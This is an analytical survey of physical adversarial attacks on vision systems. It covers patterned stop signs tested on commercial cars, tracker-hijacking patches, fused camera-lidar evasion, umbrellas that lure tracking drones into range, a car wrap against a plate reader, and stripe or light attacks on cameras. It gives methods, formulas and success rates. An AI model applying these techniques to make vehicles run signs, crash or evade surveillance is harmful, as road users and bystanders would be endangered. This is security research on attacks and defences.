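| Attack | Frames fooled at all distances | Frames fooled at the distances that matter | Runs in which the car ran the sign, after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71% before, 88% after | 33% before, 85% after | 100% at 25 mph |
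| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53% before, 70% after | 34% before, 66% after | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41% before, 62% after | 27% before, 57% after | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

At speeds where the car always stopped for an ordinary sign, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Slower cars were harder to fool because they can brake later, so the detector sees the sign from closer up before the car has to brake. The 10% result also required an extra step to smooth the pattern.

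Sceptics can fairly conclude that the high success rates in earlier papers were not evidence of danger, since a pattern could fool the detector in most frames without affecting the car. But the same experiment weakens the claim that the rest of the car's software reliably stops these attacks. The earlier attacks were optimised for the wrong distances, and correcting that required neither new materials nor knowledge of the exact tracker settings. It did require full access to the detector, and the experiment did not include driving a real car towards the signs.

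The original attacks' complete failure also depended on how the simulated car tracked objects and braked. The unimproved FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph when the car braked gently and used Apollo's tracker settings, which drop an object after only 6 missed frames. With settings from Autoware, another open-source driving system, the figure was 50%. Both figures fell to zero when the car braked hard. Jia and colleagues' requirement of 60 frames favors the car much more than Apollo's setting does.

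The system failed more often with pedestrians than with stop signs. The researchers digitally added a published T-shirt pattern to real video, and collisions occurred in about 47% of simulated runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. They list no collision rate for a plain shirt, so ordinary detection failures may explain some of these collisions.

Deleting detections at random probably made the tracker look more effective than it is. If a detector has a 10% chance of missing the sign in each frame, and the misses are independent, the chance of six misses in a row is one in a million. But a shadow across the sign could cause all six. Lu and colleagues had found that adversarial effects are consistent while the setting stays the same, which suggests that real misses come in clusters.

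### Signs that the car remembers

Trackers drop an object within a few seconds of last detecting it, but some commercial cars store road signs for much longer. In a separate study of commercial cars, also led by Wang, researchers parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one to three seconds, and took it away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds they drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, in every trial. A stop sign stayed on the dashboard until the car had passed the spot, and a speed limit appeared on the dashboard at that point. The fourth car, which recognised only stop signs, had dropped the sign within 20 seconds.

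To estimate how much this spatial memorization matters, the researchers divided the approach into segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the car can detect the sign from a distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store what it sees, there are $m = d/(vt)$ segments. They then combined the frame-level success rates $f^i$ measured over $n$ stretches of road into two system-level metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks, which must succeed in every segment, and SysAA for appearing attacks, which need only one:

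$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f^i_{HA}\big)^{m/n}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f^i_{AA}\big)^{m/n}$$

If the success rate is $x$ everywhere, these reduce to $x^m$ and $1-(1-x)^m$. With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, a hiding attack succeeds with probability $0.5^5$, or 3.1%, and an appearing attack with probability 96.9%. Raising $x$ to 0.82 brings the hiding attack to 37.1% and the appearing attack to 99.98%. To hide the sign on half of all approaches, an attacker would need an $x$ of 0.87.

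Hiding attacks are also more likely to work on a faster car, because it passes through fewer segments. Suppose the car can detect the sign from 30 metres and takes a second to store it. A pattern with an $x$ of 0.9 would then hide the sign 82% of the time at 35 mph but only 24% at 5 mph. The researchers drove the commercial cars at 5 mph for safety, so by their formula the hiding attacks faced a harder test than they would at normal road speeds.

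They applied the metric to three published hiding attacks, again with full access to the models.

| Attack | Average share of frames fooled | Estimated success once the car can remember signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the formula, not measured on the road. They are averages over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, because only the manufacturers know the true storage time. For RP2, the formula gives about 20% in the case most favourable to the attacker and almost zero when the storage time is 0.05 seconds, so the 6.6% average is a poor guide to any particular car.

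Appearing attacks, by contrast, succeed more often at the system level than their frame-level rates suggest. The hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* fooled about three times as many frames as the same paper's appearing attack, but the estimated system-level success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. Because of the system's memory, some improvements in frame-level success also barely raise the system-level rate. One design raised RP2's frame-level success at making a sign appear from below 70% to above 80%, but the estimated system-level rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

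Both formulas treat the segments as independent, but they probably aren't, because the light and the print change little during an approach. Suppose a pattern works in 90% of each segment's frames on bright days and 10% on dull ones, and half the days are bright. Its average is still 50%, but over five segments it hides the sign on 29.5% of approaches instead of 3.1%, and makes one appear on 70.5% instead of 96.9%. If all five segments always succeeded or failed together, both figures would be 50%. Dependence of this kind narrows the gap, but it can't make hiding a sign more common than making one appear, because an attack that succeeds in every segment has also succeeded in at least one.

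### Moving an object instead of hiding it

Jia and colleagues found that an attacker can also exploit a tracker's memory in a subtler way, by making an object seem to move. Their patterns make the detector lose the object's true box and report one of similar size slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the tracker's predicted position for the object, so the tracker accepts it and calculates a sideways speed. After the detector recovers, the tracker may continue the false movement for up to $R$ frames, while the real object has to be detected in $H$ frames before the tracker tracks it again.

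In 20 digitally altered video clips, three misread frames in a row were nearly always enough to mislead the tracker. Attacks that only hid the object for three frames affected the tracker in at most 25% of cases. With the recommended settings, the tracker keeps a parked car that seems to pull out in the road for two seconds, but loses a real car that seems to leave the lane for only 0.2 seconds. Needless braking should therefore be easier to cause than a collision.

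In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) put printed patches on the back of a real car and shifted its apparent position in 77.5% of tests across different backgrounds and outdoor lighting. They had access to the detector's parameters but not the tracker's. In a separate simulation with Apollo, their attack caused collisions or needless emergency stops in 81.3% of cases on average. Neither test showed a car reacting to a real patch.

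Most attackers treat a changing viewpoint as an obstacle, but Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exploit it in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*. As a car drives past a camouflaged vehicle, its viewing angle on the fixed pattern changes steadily. They optimised the pattern so that the detector's box would shift a little further towards the passing car's path in each frame, by 12, 29 and then 52 centimetres on average. The prediction software interprets this movement as a vehicle cutting in.

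Researchers rendered the camouflage onto vehicles in recorded street scenes and fed the detections into two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. In scenes they had not used to make the pattern, one set braked hard 55% of the time and the other 62%. When they made and tested patterns on the same scenes, the highest rate of hard braking was 87.5%, or 7 of 8 scenes with a van.

Hard braking depended on the shift being both large and regular. For one detector, hard braking with the first set of software fell from 57.5% to 15.8% when the researchers stopped optimising for a large shift. It fell to 26.7% when they stopped requiring even steps from frame to frame, although the final shift shrank only from 68 to 51 centimetres. This is good evidence that frame-by-frame scores miss part of what makes a car brake, but weaker evidence of a threat on the road, because the researchers used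 only cameras and chose scenes in which the camouflaged vehicle was near the car's path. In addition, a pattern made for one detector shifted another detector's boxes by at most 13 centimetres.

### When other software overrules the model

In some driving systems, one neural network takes in the camera image and outputs steering and speed, or a series of points for the car to follow, without a separate detector and tracker. Other software may still check the output. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used flat patches to attack three such systems in the CARLA simulator. They had access to each network's parameters but did not alter the system.

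Patches on the road designed to stop the car worked against all three systems. A patch of random noise had no effect on the one system the researchers tested it on, so that car wasn't stopping for just anything strange on the road. Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane all failed at first. In the two systems whose steering the researchers examined closely, the network output the wrong direction, but the car kept to its route. One system, TCP, compares the network's direction with the direction to the next GPS point on the route and uses the GPS direction if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched this rule off, the car left its lane. In the other, NEAT, the attack failed even without the GPS rule, probably because the controller smoothed out the error.

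Nothing overruled the stops, possibly because a planned route can reveal a wrong turn but not whether the road ahead is clear. The researchers calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. They tested the stopping attack in only one place and the steering attack in two, and they turned off the simulator's lighting on the patches to keep their colours stable.

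In these tests, the car's reaction changed what its camera saw next. *AD$^2$* (2026), another simulator study of such systems, warns that errors can build up in this way and notes that little research has tested it. If a car drifts slightly towards a patch, the patch appears larger in the next frame. A recording can't show that effect, because the camera follows the same path whatever the software does.

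### When a second sensor absorbs the error

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar. The usual safety argument, that one sensor can correct for an attack on the other, depends on how the software settles disagreements between them. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, a printed pattern that hides an obstacle from the camera doesn't prevent braking, but one that creates a false obstacle still triggers it. If the car brakes only when both do, the false obstacle has no effect, but the car doesn't brake for the hidden one.

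Apollo and Autoware process camera and lidar data separately and combine the results with fixed rules. Other designs feed both into a single network, which learns how much weight to give each. In these designs, having one untouched sensor does little to guarantee correct detection. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) kept such a network from detecting a car by adding a few false points above it in the lidar data, although the car was still plainly visible in the camera image. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) examines single-sensor attacks and notes that earlier work on corrupted camera input to these networks had mostly used random noise.

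Changing an object's shape can hide it from both camera and lidar. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* tested this with digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, moving points on their surfaces by up to 2 centimetres along each axis. An attack counted as a success only if the camera network and the lidar network both missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it. Across 100 recorded driving scenes, the success rate was 100% for the cone and the bench and at least 91% for the toy car. Random dents of about the same size in the cone worked in only 8% of scenes, so damage alone doesn't explain the result.

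When optimised with EOT, the cone also went undetected by both networks more than 95% of the time at distances from 5 to 35 metres, compared with about 80% without EOT. In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped in all 100 runs with an ordinary cone.

The physical tests were smaller. With a lidar on a real vehicle, the detector found a 3D-printed cube, 75 centimetres across, in 1 of 108 frames, against 84 of 99 for a plain box of the same size. The team then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested both sensors together on a model road with a cone at about one-seventh scale. The cone went undetected by both sensors at 18 of 20 positions, all within a patch 6 centimetres square. At full scale, the cone would be between 3 and 3.5 metres away, too close for a car to stop at normal speed. The physical tests of both sensors therefore don't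 cover the distances at which a driverless car would need to react.

The researchers also did not test radar, which some cars use for a separate emergency brake. They argued that such a brake would not always help, citing a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes. They added that a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes an object meant to defeat all three sensors, with smooth metal to deflect radar, a colour patch for the camera and reflective material to disturb the lidar. It also reports an experiment on recorded driving data in which attacking camera and lidar together worked better than attacking either alone.

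For road signs, a second sensor offers much less help. Lidar can measure a sign's shape and position, but the speed limit is given by printed digits. An up-to-date digital map could supply the limit. For 12 of 13 car brands that advertise sign recognition in the United States, Wang and colleagues found no evidence in the manuals or websites that the function uses anything except the camera.

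## Whether it works on commercial products the attacker cannot inspect

An outsider trying to fool one of these sign readers, a commercial drone or a commercial plate reader usually has to rely on transfer. Most of the high success rates described so far came from attackers who had the target's parameters, so they are a poor guide to what an outsider can do. Researchers have tried altered signs on commercial cars and a patterned umbrella on commercial drones, and a security specialist drove a patterned car past a plate reader. Each attack fooled at least one product under some conditions.

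### Why a pattern transfers, and what stops it

Transfer depends on how far two models agree about which changes to a picture do the most damage. Suppose an attacker changes a pattern by a small step of length $\eta$, in the direction that most increases the surrogate's error. If $g_a$ is the gradient of the surrogate's error and $g_b$ the gradient of the target's, the target's error changes by about

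$$\eta\,\|g_b\|\,S, \qquad S = \frac{\langle g_a, g_b\rangle}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

$S$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it ranges from −1 to 1. When $S$ is 1, the step harms the target as much as a white-box attacker's step of the same length. When $S$ is 0, the step has almost no effect on the target, and when $S$ is negative, the target makes fewer mistakes than before.

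Fairly small values of $S$ can be enough. A surface pattern of 512 by 512 points, with three colour values per point, has nearly 800,000 adjustable values. Two unrelated directions in a space that large would typically have an $S$ of about 0.001, so an $S$ of 0.1 means a good deal of agreement, and the damage can add up over many steps.

But the optimiser exploits whatever works on the surrogate, including quirks that no other model shares. Xie and colleagues found this when they made umbrella patterns for four open tracking networks. They scored each pattern by how far it shrank the tracker's box around the person, on a scale where halving the box every time would earn 50%. Their basic method could produce something like a small standing figure, which the tracker then followed. They also designed a cascade of shapes within shapes, so that the box would keep shrinking as the drone came closer.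 The cascade raised the average score from 34% to 54% when the attacker had full knowledge of the tracker, but lowered it from 13% to 4% when the pattern was used against trackers it wasn't made for.

The choice of surrogate also affects transfer. The umbrella pattern made on a transformer, which compares distant parts of a picture directly, transferred better than those made on convolutional networks, which build up their view from small neighbourhoods. Liu and colleagues found something similar with camouflaged cars. A pattern made on one transformer fooled convolutional detectors more often than a pattern made on YOLOv3, which is itself convolutional. They think this is because the transformer's gradients happened to lie closer to those of the other detectors. If they are right, the type of network is only a rough guide, and an attacker would want to know $S$.

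### What several surrogates achieve on open models

An obvious remedy for the quirks of a single surrogate is to optimise against several at once. Liu and colleagues took this further than most, and their 2026 results show how well it now works on detectors that anyone can download.

They measured $S$ for every pair of detectors in a pool, started with the least similar pair, and kept adding the detector least similar to those already chosen until they had four surrogates. The variety of the surrogates mattered more than their number. Two detectors with nearly the same design made a poor pair, and a fifth surrogate added almost nothing because the first four already covered its weaknesses.

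Several surrogates pull the pattern in different directions. One may push the colours on a car door one way and another the opposite way, while both agree about the roof. If the program simply adds their gradients, the two cancel on the door, and elsewhere the model with the largest gradients dominates. Liu and colleagues divided the surface into small blocks and corrected the gradients in each block separately. With one model's gradient in each column of a matrix $G$, the corrected version is

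$$G' = \sqrt{\bar\lambda}\; G\,(G^{\top}G)^{-1/2}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average strength of the original gradients. The columns of $G'$ all have the same length and stand at right angles to one another, so none of them cancels another out. The program then adds them up, with extra weight for the models that still detect the car.

Besides lowering each detector's confidence, they flattened the network's internal response to the part of the picture where the car was, because two detectors may extract similar features even if their final decision boundaries differ. The table gives success rates in simulation, where an attack succeeded if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

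| Version | The four surrogates | Unseen convolutional detectors | Unseen transformer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77% | 82% | 80% |
| No attack on internal features | 58% | 69% | 65% |
| No attack on detection confidence | 41% | 42% | 47% |
| Gradients corrected over the whole surface at once | 63% | 71% | 74% |

With the model car, the full method's rates were 66%, 73% and 71%. These are high for black-box attacks, though oddly the unseen detectors did worse than the surrogates. The choice of surrogates may partly explain the high rates. Liu and colleagues picked the most dissimilar detectors as surrogates and tested on the rest of the same pool, so each remaining detector was likely to resemble at least one surrogate. An attacker can't arrange this for a commercial product, because calculating $S$ requires the product's gradients. The results show that a pattern no longer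 has to be specific to one model, but they don't give the success rate to expect on a commercial product.

Transfer was much weaker between models that perform different tasks. A pattern made against two detectors cut the average precision of a third from 90% to 22%. On a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, the same pattern reduced the overlap between the car's true outline and the model's outline only from 84% to 80%. When the researchers included a different segmentation model among the surrogates, the overlap fell to 63%, but the attack on the detectors became weaker. An outsider may not know which kinds of network a product contains, let alone which of them controls what the machine does.

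### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on traffic signs transfer to cars on the market, using four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they named five models (a Tesla, a Toyota, a Nissan, a Mazda and a Hyundai) without revealing which four they had used. One car recognised both stop signs and speed limits, one recognised only stop signs, and two recognised only speed limits, so there were five functions to attack.

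Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: RP2, FTE and the one from *Seeing isn't Believing*. All three use flat patterns on signs. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. In white-box tests, the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better. The team generated each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and function.

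The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away to detect it, and drove past at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver would have needed it. The researchers repeated every test three times, and all the cars passed every test with ordinary signs.

| Attack | Surrogate | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | 25 mph sign, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
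|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Two combinations always worked and 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Those rates also did not predict which attack would work on the commercial cars. RP2 had the lowest, at 19%, but it worked on car 2. FTE had the highest, at 90%, and the paper that introduced it had reported fooling a commercial car, but it never worked on any of these four.

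The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% may reflect more than poorer transfer, because the first figure comes from tests on detection models and the second from tests on whole cars. If a car has five chances to store the sign, the formula for hiding attacks turns 51.6% into 3.7%, so storing signs could explain a drop of this size even if the patterns transferred as well as before. But it can't explain the differences between the cars. Car 1 was the only one that soon discarded a stored sign, which should have made it the easiest to fool, yet all six attacks failed on it. Two of the six worked on Car 2, which keeps stop signs in memory. The reason is probably something about Car 2's network or how confident it must be before it reports a stop sign.

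With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail every run in one case out of eight, so three failures for one combination prove little. The table as a whole is stronger evidence, because if success rates around 50% were common, most combinations would show both successes and failures, and none did. These attacks seem to work either nearly always or hardly ever on a given function, at least in steady sunshine at walking pace.

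An attacker with one blind attempt on an unknown car should expect to fail. But the 6.67% average badly understates the chances of an attacker who can rent the car first, because testing six printed signs is enough to learn that two of them hide a stop sign from car 2. The same search would have found nothing for the other four functions. Wang and colleagues reported car 2's weakness to its maker.

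Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every such car sold by five brands, while they tested one model from each of four. Their experiment also does not apply to appearing attacks, which a car's memory makes easier. They list one earlier appearing attack that its inventors had tried on a commercial car, a single Tesla model.

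### One umbrella and three commercial drones

The drones in *FlyTrap* gave the attackers a better result, and geometry explains part of it. These drones fly so as to keep the tracker's box the same size, and an object's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance. If the pattern shrinks the box to a fraction $r$ of its proper size, a drone that started at distance $Z$ therefore ends up at

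$$Z' = rZ$$

If the box is half its proper size, the drone moves from 12 metres away to 6. With the cascade design, $r$ keeps falling as the drone approaches, so it continues to move closer.

Xie and colleagues first tested the attack on a drone they had built, running open trackers whose parameters they knew. For safety, they carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand instead of flying it. They stopped when the tracker's box returned to its original size, which is where a drone flying itself should have stopped. They tested six patterns from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, with the same person and place as in the videos used to make the patterns.

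They counted three outcomes: the drone coming within 9 metres, where a net gun can reach it; within 6 metres, where a known projector attack can disturb its cameras; and within half a metre, where the person can hit it. All six patterns brought the drone within 9 metres every time, and five always brought it within 6 metres. Some runs started closer than 9 metres, so those figures are partly due to the drone's starting position. The half-metre test is more informative. Both cascade patterns passed it in every run, and the other four never did.

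The researchers then tested three autonomous commercial drones whose software they could not inspect. They ran ten flights with each drone and used ground markers and the drone's altitude reading to estimate its distance.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 60% |
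| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 80% |

With ten flights, a measured rate of 60% is consistent with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. But the effect itself is hard to doubt, because the Mini's controller displays the tracker's box, and in one recorded flight the box jumped to a small part of the umbrella. By then the drone was flying forward at 5 metres a second and descending at 2.5. In separate demonstrations, the researchers caught the Mini with a net gun and struck the HoverAir with the umbrella.

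Only their umbrella with the human-like figure fooled the commercial drones. It had also transferred best between the open trackers, but with a score of just 18%. Its effect on the drones was substantial despite that modest score, whereas in the car test FTE scored 90% on research models and then failed on the commercial product. The other umbrellas' failure shows that holding up an open umbrella with a loud print was not enough to fool the drones.

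It is less clear whether the successful umbrella exploited a hidden flaw in the networks. The drones may simply have followed a picture of a smaller person, though this makes no practical difference to the person under the umbrella. Xie and colleagues compared their patterns with a plain photograph of the target printed on an umbrella. On open trackers the photograph scored 36%, slightly better than their basic method. With people and places other than those in the photograph, it scored 13%, while the cascade patterns scored 34%. But the cascade patterns are not the ones that worked on the commercial drones. Testing those drones on an umbrella with an ordinary printed figure would help to settle whether the optimisation was necessary, but the published commercial flights don't include that comparison.

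Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack the Mini's check on the state of the tracking. A simpler explanation is that the Mini may have avoided crashing more because it started farther away than because of its software. To get from 2 metres away to within half a metre, a drone needs a box at a quarter of its proper size. From 12 metres, where the Mini started, it needs one at about 4%.

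The attack also needed an active user. The researchers found that it was more likely to succeed when the user crouched to hide their whole body behind the umbrella, which is easy for someone who knows about the drone but harder for someone running from it. They name weak transfer as a limitation of their method and leave improving it to later work.

### A wrapped Toyota and a plate reader

The remaining product test comes from press reports and has no published data. Bill Swearingen, who founded the security company SIXCYBER, spent about a year on a project called noRecognition. His system generates a pattern, tests it on detection software, adjusts it and tests it again. Fast Company Middle East reports 31.7 million digital tests and says the aim was to confuse several models at once. Liu and colleagues pursued the same strategy using gradients.

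In early August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock Safety plate reader. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, in a remark repeated by TechSpot. According to Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. The wrap left the number plate uncovered and targeted an earlier step, where the software decides whether the picture contains a vehicle. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media, the YouTube channel that had worked on the car, had not yet released its video.

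The video, released around the start of September, showed a weaker result. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* reports that the camera's software detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence when the car had no wrap. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

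The August reports by Carscoops and Cluley don't mention covered windows. If the Yaris at Def Con had clear windows, the two tests gave different results, and one pass in front of a camera is weak evidence against a longer trial. If its windows were covered, the early reports left out the condition the result depended on. Either way, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one that made the news. A wrap over the body and windows kept one car from triggering one camera, but there was no test of a plain wrap over the same surfaces for comparison.

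Swearingen says that the camera saves a photograph only if its software is at least 75% confident. If that is right, a hiding attack can succeed here with a smaller drop in confidence than most research requires. Liu and colleagues counted a success only when confidence fell below 50%, whereas the wrap had to lower it from somewhere above 90% to below 75%. The pattern on the bodywork could not do this reliably.

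Carscoops suggests that the camera also uses details such as the wheels and the car's heat. According to Cluley, Swearingen had already told TechCrunch that the wheels were a problem. Heat probably didn't decide the outcome, because covering the windows with vinyl was enough to change it. More likely, the clear windows and bare wheels gave the detector enough familiar parts to recognise a car.

This may not have been a black-box attack. In *The Camouflage Hoodie*, the blogger rawveg (2026) writes that Swearingen took apart the model file that ships on Flock's cameras. If this second-hand account is right, the attack did not have to rely on transfer from another model, and the obstacle was moving from digital tests to a real car, with its glass, tyres and curved panels. The account would also support the drone researchers' argument that people who can get hold of a product can extract its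 model.

Some coverage extended the result to products that nobody had publicly tested. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports Swearingen's statement that the patterns defeated 11 open-source surveillance algorithms, and concludes that they can also fool Axon's body cameras and devices running Clearview AI's face recognition. The same inference failed for 28 of the 30 combinations in the car test. It is even weaker for Clearview, because finding a person in a picture and recognising a face are different tasks, as Swearingen explained in a podcast interview that rawveg describes.

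The two Carscoops articles and Cluley's include no response from Flock Safety, so Swearingen is their only source for the 75% threshold. They also don't give the company's account of what the camera recorded on either occasion or whether its other software would have caught the car later.

### Vision-language and end-to-end models

None of these tests showed an adversarial object to a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. The tests also did not set out to attack an end-to-end driving model, the single-network kind that Wong and colleagues stopped with patches on the road. The cars in the sign test may use many kinds of network, but the researchers could observe only the dashboard.

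Those white-box attacks, like the tests in *AD$^2$*, took place in a simulator, so they are not evidence that the attacks transfer to a product or of what a solid object would do on a road. Lee and colleagues printed solid objects that misled a real machine, but it was a laboratory robot arm.

A pattern made for detectors may not carry over to vision-language models, which perform a different task. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a difference in task was enough to remove most of the pattern's effect on segmentation models. Adding one open segmentation model to the surrogates made the pattern work much better on another, so an attacker might similarly add open vision-language models, which are easy to download. These product tests did not measure how well a pattern made on an open vision-language model would work on a closed commercial one, through a camera and from several sides.

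## Whether an attacker would choose it over simpler means

Even when a pattern works on a product, an attacker may have an easier way to get the same result. Gilmer and colleagues argued this about stop signs, and RAND about military camouflage, but neither tested it on cameras. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have since tried simple methods on real sensors, and the war in Ukraine shows how one army chose to hide trucks from AI-guided drones.

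### A covered sign and a patterned sign

A bag over a stop sign hides it from any model at any viewpoint. Spatial memorization doesn't help, because the car has no earlier detection of the sign to remember. The car could learn that a sign should be there only from a digital map that lists it or a driver who knows the road.

For a supervised car, the bag is more dangerous than a pattern that fools only the vision system, because the bag also hides the sign from the driver, who could otherwise see it and brake.

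People can still read a stop sign with an adversarial pattern on it, so a human supervising the car could notice the sign and stop, but a driverless car has no such supervisor. The sign's readability may also help the attacker, because human drivers keep stopping at it and have less reason to report it than a sign covered with a bag. An attacker who wants driverless cars to fail at one junction for weeks might therefore prefer the pattern, but one who needs only a single failure has no reason to choose it.

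For appearing attacks, the simpler alternative is a real sign. Any car that recognises stop signs should detect a stolen one on a pole, and the attacker needs no surrogate model. An optimised poster is better only if people see something harmless where the car detects a sign. In both cases, the main advantage of optimisation is concealment from people, and many of the patterns that work across viewpoints are too conspicuous to provide much concealment.

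Simple objects are least useful for steering a machine, which is what the umbrella attack did. Even then, a printed photograph worked about as well as the basic optimised pattern against open trackers.

### Stripes in front of a stereo camera

Some cars, drones and robots judge distance with a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions. An object appears shifted sideways between the two pictures by $d$ pixels, and its distance is

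$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ the gap between the lenses. If $f$ is 1,000 and $B$ is 10 cm, an object 20 metres away shifts by 5 pixels. On a striped surface, the software may match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other, because they look the same. If the mistake adds 2 pixels to the shift, the computed distance drops to 14.3 metres. If it removes 2, the distance rises to 33.3 metres.

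Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, turned this ambiguity into an attack. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, both of which can influence which match the software selects. With simple repeating patterns and no adversarial machine learning, they could control how far away a real obstacle appeared. On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested the attack on a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo with lidar.

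The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

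Viewpoint is less of a problem for such patterns than for optimised ones, because the stripes and the shift between the pictures grow in the same proportion as the camera approaches. In the example, the correct shift at 10 metres is 10 pixels. Matching a stripe to its neighbour adds 4 pixels, so the software calculates a distance of 7.1 metres, which is again 29% too close. The relative error would be the same at any distance where the camera can resolve the stripes, provided the software keeps making the same wrong match.

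This is the best recent evidence for the sceptics' claim that optimisation is unnecessary, because an attacker can change driving behaviour without gradients or a surrogate model. But it also makes their argument less reassuring, since a pattern somebody put on an object still made the machine brake. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, told the university that the same errors can arise naturally, for example from the stripes of a fence. Makers therefore have a safety reason to fix the fault even without an attacker. The result applies to stereo cameras, so a car that estimates distance in some other way may be unaffected.

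### Tape, mirrors and flashing lights

An attacker who can touch the vehicle could instead put a particular kind of tape over a camera or lidar. Researchers from Munich presented this attack in August 2026 at VehicleSec, a conference on vehicle security. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that both sensors are accessible from outside the car and that owners rarely check them.

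Tape moves with the sensor, so the attacker doesn't have to plan for distance or viewing angle. Someone who wants to disrupt one particular parked car would have little reason to design a roadside object instead. A roadside object makes more sense for someone who wants to affect every car on a road, because each car would need its own tape. Tape is also no use against a drone already in the air. So the study gives more reason to doubt that an attacker would use an adversarial object for targeted sabotage, but it doesn't affect the argument about objects left unattended beside a road.

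An attacker could use mirrors for some roadside attacks. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary mirrors to make lidar miss a real obstacle or report a false one. A mirror redirects the laser pulses without needing an optimised shape, so it is a simpler alternative to the 3D-printed objects designed to fool lidar.

Light can disturb a camera from a distance, but aiming it can be difficult. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier laser attacks on car cameras needed constant adjustment, which made them hard to use in real time. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with looser requirements. It exploits high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, in which a camera merges several exposures of different lengths so that both bright and dark areas show detail. The merging relies on the light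 staying steady. Rapid pulses reach some exposures more than others, so the software combines images that don't match.

Light pulses can make a camera's image darker than it would be with no added light. On a Wyze home security camera, the median brightness was 11.2 with no light, 68.2 under continuous light and 9.0 under the pulses. In all ten trials, the camera switched on its spotlight or infrared mode as if it were in the dark. It never did this under continuous light or irregular flashing. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under continuous light. Other cameras reacted differently, and several produced brighter images.

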